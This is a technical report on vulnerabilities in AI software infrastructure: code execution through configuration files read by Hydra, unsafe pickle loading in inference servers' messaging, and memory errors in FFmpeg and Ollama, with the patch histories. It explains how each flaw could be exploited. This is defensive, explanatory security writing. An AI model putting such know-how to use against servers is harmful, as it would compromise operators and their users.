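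Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk more than it reduced it, since GPU servers are the most likely to have the package and often hold valuable passwords and data. Its own download numbers make that comparison hard to accept, because they suggest that most installations were not exposed. However, downloads are a poor measure of how many machines have the package, since automated systems download it repeatedly, while one container image that includes `kernels` can run on many servers without adding to the count.

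Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security first reported it. Transformers now ignores the dangerous internal field, along with a similar one, when it reads a configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers identify every dangerous field in advance. The `trust_remote_code` requirement reduces this risk for kernels, because it would still apply if an attacker found another way to specify one.

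Users had little reason to upgrade quickly, because the release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" only in a bullet point about kernels, without a CVE number or a severity. The CVE record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of downloads, or seven to eight million a week.

Pluto Security doesn't report any real attack that used this flaw. It does cite a malicious Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that reached the top of the site's trending list in May 2026 and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before its removal. The case makes studies of popular models on the site less reassuring. Victims had to run a script themselves, whereas an attack using CVE-2026-4372 would have required them only to load the model.

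### Function names in model settings

To load a model, a program needs the weights and a description of which layers to create and how to connect them. Many research libraries store this description as text beside the weights. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three of these libraries could run code from such text: NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

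All three used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra's `instantiate` function reads the name of a class and a set of arguments from the settings, then creates an object of that class. The libraries' developers used it only to create objects of their own classes. But `instantiate` also accepts the name of any Python function and calls it with the arguments in the settings. A plain text file could therefore do what pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions do together.

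The path from the file to Hydra differed in each library:

- **NeMo** stores a model as a tar archive with a settings file and a weights file inside. Its loader passed the settings to Hydra without checking them, apparently since at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the format in January 2026.
- **Uni2TS**, a library for forecasting data that changes over time, reads its weights only from safetensors files, which can't contain code. It took its settings from a separate `config.json` and used Hydra to process one of them.
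- **FlexTok**, which processes images, could read settings from `config.json` or from the metadata section of a safetensors file. It first decoded the metadata with a Python function that can't run code, then handed the result to Hydra, which could.

NeMo is the clearest case of a safety check that covers one loading path but not another. A NeMo archive can contain a PyTorch pickle, and Unit 42 expected PyTorch's approved list to stop any malicious code in it. But the settings file in the same archive was never checked against that list.

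NVIDIA issued CVE-2025-23304 for NeMo, and Salesforce issued CVE-2026-22584 for Uni2TS. Both are rated high severity. All three libraries now check names against an approved list before Hydra uses them. NeMo's developers had to add another check because a Python function can have several names. If one module imports another, a program can reach the second module's functions through the first, so a harmful function could have a name that begins with `nemo`. NeMo now looks up the name and checks which module the object really comes from before Hydra can call it.

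Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden names, but it only compares text, so it doesn't block alternative names. The developers warn in the documentation that users should not rely on the list alone. As of January 2026, no Hydra release included the list.

As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells a product that scans for them, so it has an interest in both finding such files and stressing the danger. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, but they aren't necessarily vulnerable, since Hydra is safe when the settings come from a trusted source.

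Cherny (2026) of Cato Networks reported another problem of this kind in NeMo, CVE-2025-33236 (CVSS score 7.8), which allowed a malicious model to run code when a user imported it.

### The cost of closing an old path

Removing an unprotected loading path is the safest response, but people often have files that need it. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki warned PyTorch users that some files would no longer load without extra steps once `weights_only` became the default. Plain dictionaries of weights would load as before. Files that stored an entire model as a Python object would fail unless the user turned the option off. Users with NumPy arrays or certain custom tensors in their files would have to approve the necessary classes, possibly over several attempts as each error revealed another missing name.

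It is unclear how many people this affected. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of pickle-only repositories needed more than PyTorch's list allows, but those repositories were all public, and private checkpoints from interrupted training runs may well contain more unusual objects.

PyTorch's maintainers kept most of the old behaviour but required users to opt in. In version 2.6, a program can still open a tar archive or a complete saved model if it sets `weights_only` to false. An environment variable also restores the old default without code changes. It affects only calls that leave the option unset, so calls that set `weights_only` to true still use safe loading.

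When a file fails to load, the error message explains how to turn the protection off and tells users to do so only if they trust the file's source. Someone who has just downloaded a model and wants it to work may turn the protection off without considering whether they trust the source. Refusing to load the file is still an improvement on the earlier behaviour, because the user at least learns that the file needs more than plain weights.

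The person who reported the Keras flaw suggested a similar remedy: Keras should stop with an error that explains the risk if someone requests safe mode for an `.h5` file. They acknowledged that this might cause minor compatibility problems. Owners of old `.h5` files would have to take the small, deliberate step of turning safe mode off for files they trusted. Ignoring the setting saved them that step but exposed everyone who relied on safe mode when opening a stranger's file, including people who had no old models.

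A breaking change can also delay security fixes that arrive with it. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed CVE-2025-32434 and changed the default for `weights_only`. A project that stayed on 2.5.1 to keep its old checkpoints working would also have kept the flaw. Upgrading and setting the environment variable would have been safer, because calls that explicitly requested `weights_only` would have used the repaired code. According to Conference Intel's summary, some projects had hard-coded the PyTorch version they required, which left their users exposed long after the fix was available. Conference Intel doesn't say whether the new default was the reason.

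Linux distributions can also be slow to ship fixes. In December 2025, eight months after the disclosure, a commenter on Red Hat's tracker noted that Fedora 42, which was still receiving updates, had an affected version of PyTorch. The commenter proposed a fix that day.

Even a change that adopts the safer setting may preserve the old behaviour for compatibility. ONNX Runtime, a program for running models in the ONNX format, has a helper function that turns on `weights_only` when it loads PyTorch files. According to onnxruntime's *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, the helper falls back to ordinary loading if the installed version of PyTorch is too old to have the option. At least one of the calls in that change is in a script that generates test data, so the immediate risk is probably small. But in a program that opened strangers' models, the same fallback would leave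 users of those older PyTorch versions without the restriction.

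## Memory errors in native libraries and file parsers

A photograph can let an attacker run code on a server if the *parser*, the program that reads the file, mishandles memory. This can happen even though a photograph holds only compressed colour values and a description of how to unpack them, unlike a pickle, which is dangerous because it can call functions. Most widely used parsers for pictures, sound and video are written in C or C++, languages that largely leave programmers to check their own use of memory.

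### What a memory error does

A program that decodes a picture first reserves a block of memory, called a *buffer*, for the result. It usually calculates the buffer's size from information in the file, such as the picture's width and height. C and C++ don't automatically check that later reads and writes stay inside the buffer. If the information is false, or the decoder misinterprets it, the program can read or write past the end of the buffer, into memory that holds other data.

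Writing past the end of a buffer overwrites whatever is stored there, which often crashes the program. But an attacker who controls the extra data and knows what lies beside the buffer may be able to change an address that the program uses to find its next instructions, making it run code the attacker chose. Reading past the end overwrites nothing, but it can copy passwords or other people's messages into the program's output.

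Python prevents both errors in ordinary code. It checks every position in a list or a string of bytes before using it, and stops with an error if the position doesn't exist. These checks no longer apply once a Python package passes the data to native code.

### Why Python servers decode media in C

AI software uses compiled code to decode files mainly because it is faster than Python. A 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million colour values. As a rough illustration, if each value took ten simple steps to decode and Python needed 50 nanoseconds per step, one photograph would take 18 seconds. Compiled code can do the same work in a fraction of a second, and a busy server may have many photographs waiting.

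Decoders also take a lot of work to write. The developers of FFmpeg, an open-source collection of audio and video software, have been adding and repairing them since 2000, and few people building an inference server would want to write their own. Often they use FFmpeg without choosing it. OpenCV, the computer-vision library in which Xiao and colleagues found most of their numbered flaws, can pass video files to FFmpeg, so a developer who opens a video with OpenCV may never learn which program decodes it.

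FFmpeg supports far more formats than most servers need. It normally chooses a decoder by inspecting the file, so whoever made the file can influence which code reads it, as with the model loaders in PyTorch and Keras. A server meant to accept only videos from phones may also accept JPEG2000, an image format more common in cinemas and archives.

### How compiled libraries get into Python packages

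Python packages that contain native code usually come as *wheels*, which are zip archives of precompiled files. A single wheel has to work on many versions of Linux, some with an old FFmpeg and some with none. The rules for portable Linux wheels therefore let them rely on only a short list of basic system libraries.

For anything else, packagers typically run a tool that copies the compiled library into the wheel and makes the package load that copy instead of the system's. It also adds a short code to the file's name so that copies in different packages don't clash. The wheel for opencv-python-headless, an edition of OpenCV for servers without a screen, has a folder of these files, including `libavutil-cac768a8.so.57.28.100`, which is part of FFmpeg.

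Most bundled libraries reach an AI system this way, which is convenient because one command installs everything. But a server can easily end up with several copies of FFmpeg of different ages, only one of which appears in the operating system's list of packages.

### The libwebp flaw of 2023

OSV's *PYSEC-2023-183* (2023) reports that opencv-python wheels included a version of libwebp, a WebP image decoder, with the vulnerability CVE-2023-4863. It lists 59 affected releases, going back to 3.2.0.8.

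Updating libwebp on the server would not have helped, because OpenCV had its own copy. As with TensorFlow's copy of curl, users had to wait for a new release of the outer package, opencv-python 4.8.1.78, which contains libwebp 1.3.2. The opencv-python package also needed its own advisory, which was published on 29 September 2023. Without it, a tool that checks only the names and versions of installed Python packages would not have connected the libwebp flaw with opencv-python.

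The count of 59 releases may be too high because the advisory lists every version before the fix as affected, a common precaution when nobody has examined each old release.

### One FFmpeg fix and where it went

CVE-2025-9951 is a flaw in FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder. A malformed image can make the decoder write past the end of a buffer, which could crash the program or let an attacker run code. An attack on vLLM later relied on this flaw. MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025), the official CVE record, gives it a CVSS score of 7.2, a high rating that also reflects a judgement that the attack is difficult.

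FFmpeg's developers responded within days. Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951* dates the original report to 4 August 2025 and the public disclosure to 8 September. Niedermayer (2025), in *[PATCH] fix j2k cdef out of array (PR #20131)*, credited Andy Nguyen of Google with finding the flaw and proposed a fix dated 5 August. FFmpeg's *Commit graph* shows that the fix was added to the main version of the code on 7 August, and FFmpeg 8.0 included it.

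The developers also fixed older release series they still maintained. FFmpeg's changelog for version 5.1.7 lists both parts of the fix, and a Fedora maintainer, commenting on Suckevicz's *Bug 2394120* (2025), confirmed that version 7.1.2 also has it.

Most people, however, get FFmpeg from a Linux distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu rather than from its developers. These distributions keep roughly the same version of each program for the life of a release. When a flaw appears, the distribution's maintainers can move to a minor update in the same series or *backport* the fix, which means adapting it to the old code.

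| Release | FFmpeg version with the fix | Date of the update | Days after 7 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 | 5.1.7 | 25 August 2025 | 18 |
| Debian 13 | 7.1.2 | 21 September 2025 | 45 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 6.1.1 with a patch | 21 October 2025 | 75 |
| Debian 11 | 4.3.9 with patches | 16 January 2026 | 162 |
| Debian 10, extended support | 4.1.11 with a patch | 12 April 2026 | 248 |
| Ubuntu 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04 | None | No fix as of 25 May 2026 | More than 290 |

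Debian 12 and 13 got the fix soonest because their maintainers could adopt a minor update FFmpeg had already prepared. OSV's *DSA-5985-1* (2025) shows that the Debian 12 update came out two weeks before the flaw was disclosed, so anyone who installed it promptly was already protected. For the other releases in the table, someone had to patch an older or different series by hand.

Debian 11's FFmpeg update took more than five months to arrive. Melara (2026), in *[SECURITY] [DLA 4440-1] ffmpeg security update* announced the update, which fixed seven flaws, including one with a CVE number from 2023. Several could only crash the program. Another was in an AAC audio encoder, so a server that only reads media would probably never run the faulty code. Releasing fixes in batches like this saves maintainers work, but it delays the fix for the most serious flaw.

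Part of the delay came from a judgement about severity. In an earlier version of Debian's *CVE-2025-9951*, the maintainers called the flaw a "minor issue" and postponed the repair until FFmpeg had fixed the same release series. A distribution has to set one priority for all its users. Postponing the repair may be reasonable for a desktop computer whose owner rarely opens a JPEG2000 file, but the same code is much riskier on a server that decodes videos from anonymous users.

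### "Backport too intrusive"

Ubuntu's maintainers decided not to fix the vulnerability in releases 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04. As of 25 May 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) listed all three as "Ignored" and "backport too intrusive", meaning that adapting the fix to the old code would change too much of it.

Debian's experience suggests that this limit is not purely technical. Ubuntu 22.04 offers FFmpeg 4.4, according to a user in the OpenCV forum thread *Does OpenCV support ffmpeg 6.x versions?*. Debian 11 has the slightly older 4.3, and Melara (2025) added the two FFmpeg patches to it. He described them as "cherry-picked", meaning copied with little or no change, but marked several other patches in the same update as backports. Freexian's *ELA-1681-1 ffmpeg security update* (2026) then covered FFmpeg 4.1 for Debian 10, which Freexian maintains now that Debian has stopped.

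Ubuntu's maintainers may still have had good reasons. A patch to old code can break something that worked, and they have to test each patch for every release they support. Debian's updates show that others thought the work worthwhile, but not how much testing Ubuntu's versions would have needed.

Even the Ubuntu 24.04 fix requires an Ubuntu Pro subscription, because it is part of Expanded Security Maintenance, as the "esm" suffix in its version number shows. The subscription is free for personal use, but someone has to sign up and connect the machine. A company that builds a container from a plain Ubuntu 24.04 image and installs the ordinary updates would not receive the fix.

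Ubuntu also listed 26.04, 25.10 and 16.04 as simply "vulnerable". The 26.04 entry may be unreliable. Ubuntu dates its last update of the page to October 2025, six months before that release came out, so it may have carried the status over from a development version.

### Records that lag behind the fix

Operators who search Debian's announcements for CVE-2025-9951 can easily conclude, wrongly, that they don't have the fix. Google reserved that number on 3 September 2025, nine days after Debian 12 had received the fix, so Debian's announcement could not have mentioned it. *Debian alert DSA-6007-1 (ffmpeg)* (Muehlenhoff, 2025) announced the Debian 13 update 12 days after the CVE record appeared, but did not list the number either.

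Debian's public tracker then listed FFmpeg 5.1.7 and 7.1.2 as vulnerable, although both contained the fix. For about three months, a Debian administrator who looked up the flaw would have concluded that no fix was available, even with it already installed. Bonaccorso, a Debian developer, corrected the entries on 17 December. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2025-9951* (2025) now lists the right versions, and Debian has added the CVE number to its pages for the Debian 12 and 13 updates.

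Other records are still wrong or incomplete. The official CVE record lists every version before 8.0 as affected, including the fixed versions 5.1.7 and 7.1.2, so a scanner that relies on it alone may raise false alarms. Wiz's page, which is labeled as AI-generated, includes the false claim that there is no official patch, although one already existed on the day of disclosure. This error is a reason for some caution about the page's two dates, though they are consistent with Niedermayer's patch.

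Maintainers also disagree. Suckevicz (2025) opened *Bug 2394111* for EPEL 9, a set of extra packages for Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar systems. The report was still open in May 2026, when the Fedora maintainer Dominik Mierzejewski commented that the 5.1 series still seemed to be affected because nobody had backported the fix. FFmpeg's own changelog for 5.1.7 indicates that somebody had, and it is stronger evidence than his comment.

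### An old FFmpeg inside a new OpenCV

The distributions' updates could not repair the copy of FFmpeg inside an OpenCV wheel. In 2026, a user unpacked opencv-python-headless 4.13.0.92 and reported to the project that it contained FFmpeg 5.1.6. The project's build instructions specified version 8.0.1. The files in the wheel dated from 5 February, six months after FFmpeg's developers had fixed the JPEG2000 flaw.

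The names of the bundled files support most of this claim. FFmpeg's component libraries have their own version numbers, and the ones in the wheel belong to the 5.1 series. These numbers generally don't distinguish 5.1.6 from 5.1.7, so the exact version is known only from the user's report. The difference matters because, of the two, only 5.1.6 has the JPEG2000 flaw.

The user suspected that the project had built the wheel in an outdated environment. OpenCV's packagers compile their wheels inside containers created from written instructions, and changing those instructions does not update an existing container image. If the build service kept using a stored image, it would have kept copying the old FFmpeg into new wheels while the project's source code named the new one. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the facts. If it is right, someone who checked only the source code would have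 thought the problem was solved.

OpenCV had a good reason to fall behind on FFmpeg's major versions. FFmpeg's developers sometimes remove functions that other programs use, and OpenCV then has to change its code before it can upgrade. Li (2025), in *[Bug 291933] graphics/opencv*, had to add such changes to FreeBSD's OpenCV package in December 2025 because it would not build with FFmpeg 8. In the OpenCV forum thread, someone recalled that the move from FFmpeg 4 to 5 "was a drag and took willpower".

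OpenCV could have removed this flaw by updating to FFmpeg 5.1.7, which had been available since August 2025, instead of moving to FFmpeg 8. Version 5.1.7 was a minor update in the series OpenCV already used, and such updates rarely require changes in other programs.

If an operator ran vLLM in a Debian 12 container and installed every update, the system's FFmpeg would have been safe from late August 2025. Installing opencv-python-headless 4.13.0.92 in February 2026 would then have added a second, vulnerable FFmpeg, which OpenCV would use. A check of the Debian packages would not detect this copy.

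The opencv-python project has since published at least one newer release, which Snyk's *opencv-python vulnerabilities* showed as about a month old in June 2026. An operator can find which series a wheel contains by looking in its library folder, and should not infer it from the build instructions. Some projects have stopped using the standard wheels. Unstructured's *feat*, a change to a document-processing tool, replaced them with a build without FFmpeg, which removed 14 known vulnerabilities from the tool's container.

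### The same mistake in a new format

Memory errors occur with new file formats as well as old media formats. GGUF, a format for storing language models, dates from 2023 and, unlike pickle, has no instruction that calls functions. A GGUF file could still make a server expose its memory, because the server's loader used the file's stated size without checking it.

A GGUF file starts with a description of its tensors, including the shape of each one, the type of number it uses and its position in the file. The numbers come afterwards. To find out how many bytes a tensor occupies, a loader multiplies its dimensions together and then multiplies the result by the bytes per number. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 33,554,432 bytes. Before reading it, the loader should check that

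starting position + size ≤ length of the file.

Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, did not make this check properly in versions before 0.17.1. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, affected *quantization*, a process that stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. If a file declared a tensor larger than the data it contained, Ollama read past the end of the data and wrote whatever came next in memory into the new model file as if it were part of the model.

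An attacker who obtained that file could recover pieces of the server's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security company that found the flaw, warns that these could include other users' conversations, the operator's hidden instructions to the model, and passwords or access keys. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1, higher than the FFmpeg flaw's 7.2, although by itself it only lets an attacker read memory, not run code. An attacker could exploit it without an account and without a victim opening anything.

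PyTorch's restricted pickle reader had a closely related flaw, in which a file could declare a different amount of data than it held. Programmers have known about this kind of error for decades, but each new format needs new parsers, and the people who write them have to remember to include every check.

Memory errors can occur even in programs written in safer languages. Ollama is written largely in Go, which normally stops a program from reading past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News traces the flaw in Ollama to its use of a Go package named `unsafe`, which lets programmers bypass that protection. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw by comparing the declared number of elements with the actual size of the buffer before quantization begins.

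The number of servers at risk is uncertain. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and The Hacker News reported that the flaw probably affected more. But some of the reachable servers may already have had the fix. Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, whereas a Hacker News report on separate flaws in the Windows version says it accepts connections only from its own computer. The default evidently depends on how people install Ollama.

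Many users probably got the fix through routine updates before they heard of the flaw. The CVE record appeared on 4 May 2026, according to GCVE (2026), and Cyera published its advisory the next day. By then Ollama had reached at least version 0.22.0, several releases after the repair. Users who waited for a security warning before updating had been running vulnerable software until then. Updating can't undo a leak, so Cyera advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to replace the keys and passwords it held.

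## Flaws copied from one inference server to another

The developers of several inference servers used pickle to read messages between the parts of a single server. Anyone who could connect to the right port could send their own pickle and run code on the server, without persuading anyone to load a model. These internal messages look safer than model files and images, which come from outside.

### How a server's processes exchange objects

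An inference server splits its work among processes partly so that one job doesn't hold up another. If a single Python process decoded images and also fed the GPU, one user's large image could delay everyone else's answers. Separate processes don't normally share Python objects, so the sender has to turn each request into bytes for the receiver to rebuild.

When a model runs on one machine, these messages never need to leave that machine. But operators of large models often spread the work over several machines, so the messages cross a network. With *tensor parallelism*, several GPUs each do part of the arithmetic for every layer. With *disaggregated serving*, some machines process the prompt and send their *KV cache* to others that generate the answer. The KV cache holds intermediate results, which save the model from processing the whole text again for each new word. Most of the flaws in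 this section are in code for arrangements like these.

ZeroMQ delivers each message as plain bytes and leaves the program to interpret them. Its Python library, pyzmq, has a function called `recv_pyobj()` that waits for a message, passes the bytes to pickle and returns the resulting object. A matching function, `send_pyobj()`, pickles an object and sends it. Developers can move almost any object between processes with one line of code at each end, without defining a message format.

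*GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5*, cert.dk's copy of a vLLM advisory, describes the function's call to pickle as implicit. The function's name doesn't include the word "pickle", so a developer who searched a project for that word could miss the call. Since a pickle can call functions while a program reads it, the sender of a message decides what the receiver runs.

Exchanging pickles does little harm between two processes that nobody else can reach. The danger depends on the *socket*, the endpoint where a program receives network connections. A program can make its socket listen only on localhost, an address that other machines can't reach, or on every network interface the machine has. If the socket listens on every interface and the program doesn't check who is connecting, any machine that can reach the port can send it a pickle.

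### The six ShadowMQ projects

Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, first noticed this problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo reported the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, on 24 September and Meta fixed it on 10 October, according to The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025). The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.3, though Snyk rated it 9.3.

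Oligo Security's researchers then examined other inference servers. In November 2025 they described nearly the same flaw in five more projects, named this group of flaws ShadowMQ, and argued that the flaw had spread because developers copied each other's code.

| Project | Evidence about where the code came from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | None; the researchers found the flaw here first | JSON, in version 0.0.41 |
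| vLLM | None | A new engine by default; the old one kept the flaw |
| SGLang | A comment in the file: "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | The researchers' statement that it borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | msgpack, in version 25.6 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | A nearly identical pattern | HMAC authentication, in version 0.18.2 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | A nearly identical pattern | None in November 2025 |

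The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file has an opening comment crediting vLLM. Oligo Security reports that Modular Max Server borrowed code too, but quotes no file. Oligo doesn't trace where the code in TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve came from. Their developers may also have copied it, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence, because programmers who want to send Python objects over ZeroMQ will naturally use the function pyzmq provides for it.

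The start of the chain is also unclear. The Hacker News called the Llama Stack flaw the root cause of the others. Oligo Security's report supports only the claim that its researchers saw the flaw there first. It gives no evidence that vLLM's developers took code from Meta.

The researchers also searched the internet for the distinctive bytes that open a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of exposed sockets, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in use. But many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, and the researchers couldn't tell from these bytes whether a program passes its messages to pickle, so the number of vulnerable inference servers could be much smaller.

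Not every installation of an affected server was at risk. GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* limits the Max Serve flaw to servers where the operator had turned on an experimental KV-cache feature. Vulners' *CVE-2025-60455* lists it as exploitable only by someone with local access, which is hard to reconcile with Oligo Security's description of a flaw that attackers could exploit over a network.

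### What each repair stops

Meta's switch to JSON removed the danger of running code during deserialization. Since JSON holds only basic types, the receiver has to build its own objects and can check the values first.

JSON doesn't identify the sender, though. A stranger who can connect to the socket can still send well-formed requests, which might use up GPU time or feed false data to another process. In *fix*, lucrbvi (2026) proposed switching the inference server LightLLM from pickle to JSON and, for this reason, recommended adding authentication. JSON is also awkward for pictures and tensors. Because it is a text format, a program has to write their bytes as characters, and the usual encoding makes them about a third larger.

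Modular's developers chose MessagePack (msgpack), which stores basic types similar to JSON's in a compact binary form and can carry raw bytes directly. In its basic form, it gives the same protection as JSON and, like JSON, does not verify who sent the data. Developers can also add their own types with custom decoding functions, so its safety depends partly on what those functions do.

NVIDIA's developers added message authentication with HMAC, a method in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short tag from the message:

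tag = HMAC(key, message).

The receiver recomputes the tag from the bytes that arrive and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Someone without the key can't produce a valid tag. The receiver has to check the tag before deserializing the message.

HMAC lets a server reject messages from senders who don't have the key, but it doesn't limit what an accepted message can do. If the server still uses pickle to read messages, an attacker who takes over one machine with the key can run code on the others. HMAC also doesn't encrypt messages, so anyone who can observe the network can still read users' prompts. Using both HMAC and a data-only format protects against more attacks than either repair alone.

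The vLLM developers switched to a new engine and left the flaw in the old one. Oligo Security lists the switch as a fix, but The Hacker News says that the flaw remains unfixed and that the new default engine avoids it. The Hacker News description is closer to the maintainers' advisory, which OSV reproduces.

Pyzmq's `recv_pyobj()` still passed incoming messages to pickle in the LMDeploy flaw of 2026, although The Hacker News had reported in January 2025 that pyzmq's developers had also fixed the problem. Whatever they changed did not make the function safe for untrusted data. Changing it to refuse pickles would presumably break every program that relies on it.

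### More servers in 2026

Researchers repeatedly found the same kind of flaw in 2026, including in code that developers added after the Llama Stack and vLLM flaws became public.

| Published | Server and CVE | Vulnerable part | Score | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | LightLLM, CVE-2026-26220 | Disaggregated serving | 9.3 | Proposed change still open in May |
| 12 March | SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Image and video generation; separate encoders | 9.8 each | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
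| April | KTransformers, CVE-2026-26210 | Scheduler | 9.3 | Versions up to 0.6.3 still vulnerable in July |
| 16 July | SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Backup system for models split across GPUs | 9.1 | Not confirmed |
| 20 July | KTransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | Scheduler | 9.3 | Fixed in the source code after 0.6.3 |
| August | LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | Disaggregated serving | 9.3 | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| 14 September | LightLLM, CVE-2026-90919 | Not confirmed | Critical | Not confirmed |
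| 7 October | LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Shared cache server | 9.8 | Fixed in 0.5.6 |

The scores of 9.3 use a newer version of the CVSS scale than the others, so a small difference between two rows means little. Each score measures severity when an attacker can reach the vulnerable feature. Many of these features are optional, and a server that doesn't use them is not exposed.

SGLang had the longest series of problems. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the first two SGLang flaws in the table. Orca reported that SGLang's developers had added one of them on 5 November 2025, in a module for generating pictures and video. The module's socket listened on every network interface, and the code ignored the server's setting for choosing a narrower address, so even an operator who had set it correctly would have been exposed. The second vulnerable component, maintained by a different group of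 developers, contained the same two mistakes.

Stepansky reported the flaws on 4 February 2026. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that helps researchers and software makers coordinate disclosures, also tried to reach SGLang's maintainers. According to Orca Security, they did not reply, and no fix existed when it published its account. CERT/CC issued its own notice, VU#665416, on 12 March and last revised it on 7 April. The notice now names version 0.5.10 as the fix, but users who read only the early accounts could still think that no fixed version exists.

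Three months after that revision, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) described another SGLang socket that accepted pickles from the network without authentication. The socket belonged to a backup system for *expert parallelism*, a way of placing different parts of one model on different GPUs.

The two KTransformers records may describe a single flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* and Lutra Security's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) both describe a scheduler that listened on every network interface and unpickled any data it received. The first record covers versions up to 0.5.3, and the second covers versions up to 0.6.3. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* lists no confirmed patch for the first. Anyone who upgraded to 0.6.3 because the first record stopped at 0.5.3 would still have had the flaw.

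VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy's server checked whether an object was of the expected type only after `recv_pyobj()` had unpickled it, which was too late to stop a malicious pickle from running code.

An attacker could also exploit LMDeploy without reaching its messaging socket. When two LMDeploy servers worked together, one received the other's address in a web request and connected to it. Unless the operator had set up access keys, the server accepted that request from anyone, so an attacker could supply the address of their own machine. A firewall that blocked incoming connections to the messaging port would not have helped, because the server made the connection itself. *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide for operators, recommends access keys for those who can't upgrade immediately but warns that they don't replace the fix,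 which changed the message format from pickle to JSON.

In its 20 August assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-76850*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency noted that a demonstration of the attack was already public and that attackers could automate it.

LightLLM's first flaw was in connections that used WebSocket, a web technology for two-way messages, instead of ZeroMQ. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), the machine that coordinated disaggregated serving passed incoming data straight to pickle. Two weeks after that record appeared, lucrbvi proposed replacing pickle with JSON, but LightLLM's maintainers had not accepted the change by May. In September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed another critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM.

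### Safer formats that still led to pickle

LMCache stores KV caches so that inference servers such as vLLM can reuse them. Its developers had already adopted msgpack for messages to its standalone cache server, which should have prevented this kind of flaw. The problem was in an *extension type*, a custom type that msgpack lets developers define. An extension value consists of a type number and raw bytes. The msgpack library passes the bytes to a function that the program's developers wrote.

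For one of these types, LMCache's function passed the bytes to pickle, so a valid msgpack message could contain a pickle that ran as soon as the server decoded it. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) notes that the pickle ran while the server was reading the message's arguments, before it checked what type of message it was.

vuln.today's *Lmcache* gives the name of the class responsible, `DeviceIPCWrapper`. "IPC" stands for inter-process communication, so the class probably let processes share data held on a GPU. That would explain why msgpack's basic types were not enough. A reviewer who saw msgpack at the socket might reasonably have assumed that messages could contain only data.

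LMCache's server listened only on localhost by default, which protected people who ran everything on one machine. The project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, set the server to listen on every network interface. Operators who copied the example would have exposed the socket to the network without choosing to. In the project's official containers, the server also ran as root, with full control inside the container.

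The flaw had no fix when the security company JFrog disclosed it on 7 October 2026. Nine days later, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as fixed. The new version doesn't use pickle in these messages and accepts only approved msgpack types. Its example deployments listen on localhost, and its containers no longer run the server as root. The developers also changed the message format, so operators should probably upgrade the cache server and its clients together. OffSeq doesn't mention any new authentication, and without it a server open to a network would still accept messages from anyone who can reach it.

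A patch that CERT/CC proposed for SGLang could also have let malicious messages reach pickle. It tried to read each message as msgpack and used pickle if that failed, so that parts of SGLang that still sent pickles would keep working. But a malicious pickle isn't valid msgpack either, so it would also have been loaded with pickle. Orca Security considered this fallback acceptable as a temporary measure only because the patch also made the socket listen on localhost by default, which would keep attackers on other machines from reaching it.

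As with Keras's old loading code, whoever supplied the data could choose the unsafe reader by sending the older format.

### Copying or convenience

Oligo Security's report attributes all of these flaws to one project copying another. Orca Security gives a simpler reason, which is that pickle is convenient for developers who care most about speed. If Orca is right, separate teams could easily have made the same mistake without seeing each other's code.

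Copied flaws should appear in files that share text and structure. If developers instead chose pickle independently, it should also appear alongside different messaging systems and in components that have little else in common.

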